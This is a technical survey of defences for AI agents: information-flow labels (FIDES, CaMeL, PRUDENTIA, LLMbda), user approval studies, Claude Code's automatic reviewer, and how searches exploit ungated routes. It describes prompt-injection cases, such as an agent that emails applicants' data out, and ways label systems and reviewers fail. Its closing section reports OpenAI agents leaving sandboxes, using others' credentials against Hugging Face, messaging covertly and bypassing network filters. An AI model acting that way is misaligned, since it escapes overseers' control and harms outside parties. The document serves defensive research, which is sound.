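When a tool returns data, FIDES checks the label on each field. If a field would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner might therefore see a transaction's date and amount but not its description, which a stranger wrote. The planner can pass the hidden text to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and it can no longer take some actions.

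The planner can also limit the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. For example, if a user wants a calendar entry created when any recent email requests a meeting, the planner has the isolated model check for such a request and receives only "yes". It then has the isolated model put the details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted "yes" but block an untrusted paragraph. The argument is that one bit is too small to hold an injected instruction.

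### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without defences and none against FIDES. With FIDES's policy checks off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could open a variable and carry on. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack shows the cost:

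| | No defence | Labels on an ordinary agent | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with labels. But average task completion across the four environments fell from 84% with no defence to 50% with FIDES, partly because the model handled variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

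No attacks succeeded, partly because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every attack in the benchmark. A company has to work out for itself which fields an attacker could write to.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models. They split AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent directing the others, and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. Attacks succeeded in these shares of them:

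| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers set no policies on data in these runs, so the improvement came from separating planning from reading. They warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, since injections succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition. AgentDojo's fixed attacks now leave little room for a defence to improve the strongest models' results.

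Every attack that got past CaMeL happened when one agent instructed another. In a separate demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction, which the directing agent's planner never saw. But the program pasted the summary into a written instruction for a notification agent, whose own planner treated all of it as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

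The researchers' remedy, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

### Does planning ahead cost too much?

Most of the ordinary tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes an extra step became necessary only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without accounting for the difference. On AssetOpsBench, a collection of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The reduction was 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners seem to recover only some of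 the loss.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair. They require the defended agent to finish without help, while the undefended one takes consequential actions that a real product would ask a person to approve. They propose counting approvals. If $v_i$ is the number of calls in task $i$ that need a person's approval, the completion rate with at most $k$ approvals per task is

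$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of completed tasks with } v_i \le k}{\text{number of tasks}}.$$

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES in three ways. It shows the planner which labels and policies apply, requires it to justify opening a variable, and lets it ask the user to endorse the contents. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can do all ten without asking again. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent request for declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the recipient and the situation.

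With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the agents compared as follows:

| | Completed without approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

This answers the objection well for a capable model. With GPT-4o, however, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also roughly tripled the text GPT-4o had to process on banking tasks. No real users took part, and the count assumes a person would approve every necessary call.

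*APPA* (2026) describes another way to continue after a block, in which a monitor works out which permitted steps or approvals would let the task proceed. Each exception applies to a single call.

### Who writes the labels

Labels usually come from code that developers wrap around each tool. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also needs a policy for every tool, and that a company with hundreds of interfaces can end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Users have little control over labels or policies. Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that systems with labels often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools. CaMeL and FIDES build their policies into the system, while PRUDENTIA lets users override them case by case.

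All three systems depend on the tools being trustworthy. If the mail tool labels a stranger's message as trusted, or a currency converter secretly copies its input, the labels give no protection.

Software can take some labels from a web page's structure. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, labelling posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. The software hid the untrusted text in variables. Injected instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals. SPIDES, included in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly passes labels from page elements to checks on clicks and typing.

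The browser tasks suited this method unusually well because the agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it, which it could do without reading the post. An agent choosing a hotel from guests' reviews would have to base its decision on untrusted text.

### When a yes or no decides everything

A one-word answer can determine what an agent does, even though it can't hold an instruction. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release. An answer of "yes" carries only one bit, but it causes the workflow to send confidential data out of the company. CaMeL has a related weakness, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. Untrusted data can select which of the program's existing branches runs, although it can't add a step.

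Small answers can also reveal more when combined. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities, enough to reveal the last three digits of an account number. Costa and colleagues left the small-answer exception out of their AgentDojo tests, so the lack of successful attacks in those tests doesn't show whether the exception is safe.

Zhou and Zhang propose checking what each source has the authority to decide, however short its reply. The hotel's message is allowed to supply the total on a receipt, but not to decide whether the employee has confirmed the claim. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the hotel legitimately influences some decisions. If the assistant asks whether a message is an October receipt, a false "yes" could be the first step in adding the £90 taxi fare to the claim.

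### Proving that the labels hold

A label is useful only if it follows the data everywhere, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that CaMeL's labels don't. Their example, slightly simplified, reveals whether a secret bank balance is above a threshold:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
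```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and public, and the program sends the email. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no email. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, but here skipping the assignment reveals that the balance is high.

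Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the code around the interpreter. That code retried failed programs without tracking labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt could reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts could extract all of it. Multi-CaMeL inherits the first flaw but not the second, because it doesn't retry.

FIDES's formal guarantee covers direct copying of secrets but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value and conversation carries a label. They used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to prove a property called noninterference. Roughly, changing the protected inputs can't change the probabilities of what an observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that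 a model generates while the program runs. Developers can relax a label only through an explicit `endorse` instruction, which a reviewer can find.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. Attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The theorem takes the labels and endorsements as given, so an agent that endorses a hotel's message can still act on an instruction hidden in it.

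## Who approves an action: the user, a standing rule or a model

Several of the gates described so far leave the final decision to the user. PRUDENTIA prompts the user to endorse untrusted data, Progent prompts for approval before a policy widens, and the expense assistant can't submit October's claim until the employee confirms its lines. Tests of such systems have mostly excluded users, so they don't measure how often a user would approve a harmful action.

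Instead of asking the user to approve an action, a system can apply a standing rule she wrote in advance or have a second model decide for her.

### What phone users noticed and what they wanted

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions at installation. To find out whether people read these lists, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

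Even users who pay close attention to permission requests can't express what they want with one answer at installation, because their wishes change with the situation. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android, which collected about 27 million data points on when apps used protected data. They then asked participants whether they had expected particular requests and would have wanted to block them. At least 80% of participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. They cared whether the access fitted what the app was doing at the time. For example, someone may want a map app to have her location while she is navigating but not while the phone is in her pocket.

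It is hard to act on both findings. The second suggests asking about each use in its context, but the first suggests that people would stop reading the questions, and those 36 phones would have generated more questions than anyone could answer.

### How carefully people approve an agent's actions

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although plans may also be wrong more often than single commands are dangerous.

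A controlled study gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give the full breakdown:

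| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed, so requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Testers also became less careful as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

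Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they had no code of their own to lose. The dangerous commands were obvious, so the study provides little evidence about actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

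Developers themselves also report that approval is often cursory. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful about actions. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

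Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many such stories they heard and how many actions they approved. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, reported reviewing several sensitive kinds of action more closely.

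Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

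Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers, who may overstate how careful they are. The surveys also show that people pay more attention to some requests than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. A system that asks for approval only in these cases is more likely to get a considered answer.

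Tired users also write rules that are too broad. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python`, which allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

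### How the automatic reviewer works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews actions in the user's place. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan by version 2.1.283, though users can choose another mode. A project's settings file can't select the mode that skips permission checks, so code downloaded from a stranger can't use that file to turn the checks off.

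Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an action gets through:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. Tools that only read or search, and commands that a narrow rule of the user's allows, run without review. Auto mode sets aside broad rules such as the one for Python.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
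3. Other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to the reviewing model. It first gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If that answer is to block, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Its second answer decides.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

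The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent can't argue the reviewer into approving something. Leaving out tool results keeps most injected text away from the reviewer. But the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

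Anthropic measured the reviewer's errors on three sets of actions: real tool calls by its employees, real "overeager" actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised, and artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both answers | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

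The second answer can only release actions that the first one blocked, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses. If the first answer misses a share $m_1$ of overeager actions and the second releases a share $r$ of those it caught, the total share missed is

$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,r.$$

With $m = 0.17$ and $m_1 = 0.066$, $r$ is about 0.11, so reconsidering releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first answer had caught. It also releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first answer had blocked, which reduces false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. Many users would accept this tradeoff for an agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour.

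The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorise overwriting a project's shared history.

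Anthropic also published data from later versions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against Claude models. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode's reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

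### Why an independent test found far more misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on harder cases. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for work such as clearing out old files on servers. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves open exactly which items the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the benchmark's correct answer. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

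Part of the gap comes from step 2 above, because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the reviewer. When an agent lacked the usual command for removing something, it often got the same effect by editing the file that recorded the item's state. In the clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions that went too far. Version control can restore an edited file, but it may not reverse what other software did after reading the edit. The gap appears to have lasted, since *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested version 2.1.288, notes that file operations Claude Code already allows inside the working directory still skip the reviewer.

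The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did examine. It blocked 29.7% of the excessive actions and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so on these tasks its decisions barely separated the two. Making it stricter would mostly have blocked more legitimate work.

The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different material. Anthropic used 52 actions that someone had considered wrong in ordinary sessions, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests with unclear limits. Neither figure predicts how often auto mode fails in daily use, which depends on how often people give vague instructions. "Clean up the old ones" is a natural instruction to type, but it leaves out information the reviewer needs. The benchmark dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

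### What happened when users wrote the rules

Letting users say beforehand what they authorise seems better than having a model guess. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying $12 travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet or reading bank transactions.

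The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Review by a model.** The model had allowed 8 actions in advance and left 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

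| | Every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The 14.5-point difference between standing rules and model review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

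The rules mostly failed because participants put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant then asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. In the private-information category, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate.

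Approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake, since a traveller may be glad to be offered insurance. But under standing rules, the assistant asked 56 times about an overreach action that the same person had said beforehand it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these requests. They still felt in control, and their ratings of control didn't differ reliably between the arrangements.

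In the model-review group, the model picked out every overreach action and passed it to a person, but people approved nearly half of them. Sending users only the doubtful cases reduces the number of prompts, but it doesn't ensure that they will refuse actions that overreach.

Some features of the experiment limit these conclusions. The actions had no real consequences. The four categories were broad, so a "never" rule for deleting would also have blocked deletions that the task required, and "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. Yan later recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone, but the difference was slightly larger among those recruited earlier. The approval rates when asked aren't fully comparable, because people who were firmly against an action could have avoided the question by choosing "never".

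Broad rules also need software that recognises which tools they cover. Yan built a separate system that used a language model to sort tools into categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut that to 11% but increased unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The test didn't include misleading descriptions.

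### How existing products divide the work

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed systems for user permissions, mostly from research papers, with five commercial agents. They looked for three properties: little effort for the user, policies with a formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. Each proposal had at least one, but none fully achieved all three. Twelve reduced the user's effort, usually by accepting policies in ordinary language or by predicting them. Of these, five also enforced policies consistently and two gave them a formal basis, but none did both. Policies in ordinary language are easy to write but hard to enforce exactly. Yan's experiment also suggests that making rules easy to set doesn't necessarily get people to commit to them.

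The five products, which Michael and Roesner examined in May and June 2026, tended either to ask often or to leave decisions to a model that the user could hardly control:

| Product | How it handled permission | Problem they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | under "Needs approval" it once created an email draft without asking |
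| Claude Cowork | asked for access to folders | an old session kept its access, and the user couldn't withdraw it in the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | asked about every action that had a permission | no way to approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | no permission settings for its remote browser | it could open Gmail without asking |
| Codex | asked by default, with an optional model reviewer | the reviewer covered every tool in a session or none |

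The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most worrying of these because users who chose the "Needs approval" setting had reason to think they would see each request. The only way to be sure that a tool would not run without their approval was to block it. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

The products did better than the research at letting users change their minds. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let people alter or withdraw a permission after setting it. Two others changed their policies based on what users approved or denied, but gave users no way to prevent or undo the change. Salerno and colleagues argue against treating repeated approvals as lasting preferences, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. Yan suggests a safer use of the same information. After a user approves several messages to one recipient, the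 software could propose a rule for that recipient and let the user accept or reject it.

### Which decisions suit a rule, a model or a person

Rules suit decisions that somebody can make in advance and that software can check exactly, such as the £500 ceiling, the list of hotels and the ban on opening contracts. Software applies these rules the same way every time. To be useful, such a rule has to allow or forbid something narrower than "spending money", specified for example by amount, recipient or folder. A rule set to "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when the user is busier.

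A model suits varied actions that nobody could list beforehand, provided that mistakes are easy to reverse. Shell commands inside a coding agent's sandbox are the obvious case. Users there often approve nearly everything or switch the prompts off, and a model reviewer does better than that. Anthropic itself says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. Given its record on vague requests, auto mode shouldn't be the only check on an action that nobody can undo. A model also shouldn't be able to override a rule. It is safer to let it only block further actions.

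That leaves the user to make the decisions that depend on something only she knows, such as what she meant by a request. She should be asked rarely, and while she can still change the outcome. For a long task, one question at the end may be too late. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since an early error can spoil everything after it. The question should also show what will change and whether she can reverse it. The survey of developers who inspected diffs suggests that people check more carefully when they have something concrete to look at, although a survey can't establish that the diffs caused this.

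A person's refusal often needs a rule to enforce it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. A "deny" button usually conveys only "don't open that file", not "don't use what is in that file". If the employee refuses to let the expense assistant read a contract, the system should block the contract for every tool for the rest of the task.

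The expense assistant reads 30 files and 25 messages. If it asked about each one, the employee would answer 55 prompts before seeing the claim. After about that many prompts, Anthropic's testers were blocking only one dangerous command in twenty. Standing rules can decide all of these reads without asking her. The assistant has no command line, so it has little need for a model to review its actions. The employee then answers one prompt, which shows each line of the claim beside its receipt and gives her a fair chance of noticing a forged receipt.

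## How learned systems have reached what a gate was meant to withhold

Whether a gate is a rule, a reviewing model or a person, it can refuse only the requests it receives. Protected information sometimes leaks by a route that nobody thought to guard, and several permitted actions can together have a forbidden effect. Systems produced by training or another kind of automatic search are especially likely to use such routes, because the search favours whatever scores well.

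### Why a search finds the routes left open

Suppose a developer trains the expense assistant by rewarding it for each October receipt it finds. In some practice runs, a gate blocks the folder that holds a receipt, but a copy remains in a cache that no rule covers. A version of the model that happens to open the cache scores higher than one that reports a missing receipt, so training strengthens whatever led it there, even if the model had no intention of getting around the gate.

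Let $X$ be everything the system is able to do and $I$ the part of $X$ that the designer had in mind. If the score $S$ depends only on the result, then

$$\max_{x \in X} S(x) \ge \max_{x \in I} S(x),$$

because $X$ includes everything in $I$. When the left side is strictly larger, the best-scoring behaviour is one the designer didn't plan for. The search may still miss it. A penalty for opening the cache would also change the scores, but the developer can only penalise what she knows about or can detect.

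Such unplanned routes fall into four kinds, and one incident can involve several:

| Route | What happens | Example with the expense assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ungated signal | guarded information shows up in something unguarded | a list of recent documents includes the clients' names |
| Permitted combination | each action is allowed, but the result isn't | it copies the name of a second hotel guest from a receipt into the spreadsheet, which the finance clerk can open |
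| Borrowed authority | the system uses rights that belong to someone else | the clerk's spreadsheet program runs a formula that the assistant wrote |
| Flaw in the gate | the check gives the wrong answer or doesn't run | a mistyped entry in the proxy's list admits a stranger's site |

### The circuit that picked up radio

One example of an ungated signal comes from electronics. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted a circuit that worked without one.

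1. He plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches, which a computer could set to connect them in any arrangement.
2. A genetic algorithm generated switch settings, tried each on the real board and scored the output.
3. It kept the best settings and recombined high-scoring ones to make the next generation.

For outputs above 60 Hz, the score was

$$F = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right).$$

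Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency and $k$ a constant. The target was 25,000 Hz. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds, so a steadier signal scores higher. At 60 Hz or below, the score depended only on $a$, which kept 50 Hz mains hum from counting as oscillation. Layzell gave credit for strength alone, even if the output was noise, because transistors almost never oscillate by chance and evolution needed a starting point.

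Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which stayed steady long enough for the circuits to score well. The board's printed tracks acted as the aerial.

Nobody had given the circuit a sensor. Layzell had anticipated one stray signal, the mains hum, and excluded it, but the score did not depend on the source of any other signal. Some of the real oscillators unexpectedly stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on an electrical connection through the oscilloscope that measured them, and failed without it.

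Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of evolution will "potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". They argued that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the simulation's programmer has to specify in advance every way the surroundings can affect the circuit. A permission table has the same limitation, since it covers only the channels somebody listed.

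The experiment also shows how much the choice of score affects which circuits are selected. Sampling for longer might have exposed the fluctuating frequency and ruled out the radio circuits. Those circuits would presumably have failed in a room without those computers.

### Phone apps and a sensor that responds to speech

On phones, people rather than learned systems searched for ways around permissions. Advertising and analytics companies have a commercial reason to obtain data that identifies or locates a user, and their engineers can look for a route that Android's permissions don't cover.

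Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, measured how often apps sent protected data they had no permission to read. They ran 252,864 versions of 88,113 apps on phones with a modified version of Android and recorded what each one sent while software tapped and swiped at random for ten minutes.

Forty-two apps were caught sending the phone's network hardware address without permission, and 13 were caught sending its permanent identifier. Five sent the address of the user's Wi-Fi router, which can reveal the user's location, and one sent exact locations. Code that could obtain the hardware address was present in 12,408 apps, 748 of which lacked the permission. The counts of apps caught are lower bounds, partly because the tests tapped the screen at random, which rarely gets past a login screen.

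Much of the responsible code was in libraries that app developers had added for advertising, maps or games. Two libraries had apps with permission to read the identifier leave it where apps without permission could find it. One advertising library first requested the router's address properly and used an unguarded method only after Android refused.

Google announced fixes for many of these problems in Android Q, released as Android 10. Reardon and colleagues objected that people with older phones might not be able to upgrade, and wanted Google to patch every supported version.

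Designers can also leave a signal ungated because they don't realise what it contains. A phone's gyroscope measures rotation, and in 2014 neither Android nor iOS required permission to read it. *Gyrophone* (Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly, 2014) showed that nearby speech leaves traces in the gyroscope's readings. About half the time, software trained on those readings correctly identified which of ten people was speaking. It recognised spoken digits with 65% accuracy when it had learned from the same speaker, and at most 26% when it hadn't. Guessing would be right about one time in ten. The researchers didn't recover ordinary conversation, but recognising digits can expose part of a card number.

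One proposal was to pass apps only changes slower than 20 Hz, which keeps most of a phone's movement and removes the frequencies of speech. An app that needed more would have to request permission. Some browsers already limited web pages to 20 or 25 readings a second, which suggests that many uses would still work with the filter.

Android 12 later limited motion sensors "to protect potentially sensitive information about users", according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*. Android Developers' *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)* puts the limit for apps without a special permission at 200 readings a second, the same maximum that Michalevsky and colleagues had worked with. The limit blocks the much faster sampling that some gyroscopes support, but it would not by itself have prevented their result.

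### What AI agents reached in 2026

Three findings concern agents at OpenAI:

- In July, agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after which OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and tightened isolation, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
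- OpenAI also found that agents it meant to keep apart had exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and has since put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning.
- In September, an agent in a training run without live internet access reached an outside chatbot through a gap in network filtering, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports, and OpenAI added two independent blocks and paused work with its most capable models.

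The September case resulted from a flaw in the gate. The July attack used both flaws and borrowed authority, because the agents logged in with other people's credentials. The agents' exchange of messages was partly a permitted combination, because they had legitimate access to the shared service for another purpose.

Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", but went too far in adding that the AI didn't know it was hacking. In the reasoning that OpenAI later published, one agent described an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before the group went ahead. An agent optimising for a goal may act without malice and still recognise a boundary.

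Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Three outside researchers had a total of six days at the company to form their own view, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days.

### Would better engineering be enough?

These incidents can be read as the result of bad configuration that somebody could have avoided. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board. A customer of Modal, a cloud platform that the agents also used,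 had let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, according to Modal's technology chief (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either of the two blocks that OpenAI added after the September incident would have prevented the access.

The other reading is that more capable agents will keep finding gaps, however diligent the engineers are. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after the July security incident, but its timeline dates both the rebuild and the agents' regained internet access to 8 July. Some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, so no checklist would have included them. OpenAI also measured more probing of off-limits infrastructure as training progressed in a run that contributed to the main model. The September gap appeared after the July repairs, in a training run whose reward already penalised the behaviour.

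Pressure to finish a task seems to matter as well as ability. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, because they believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing. An agent can therefore act on a mistaken belief about how it is scored, and correcting the real scoring may not stop it.

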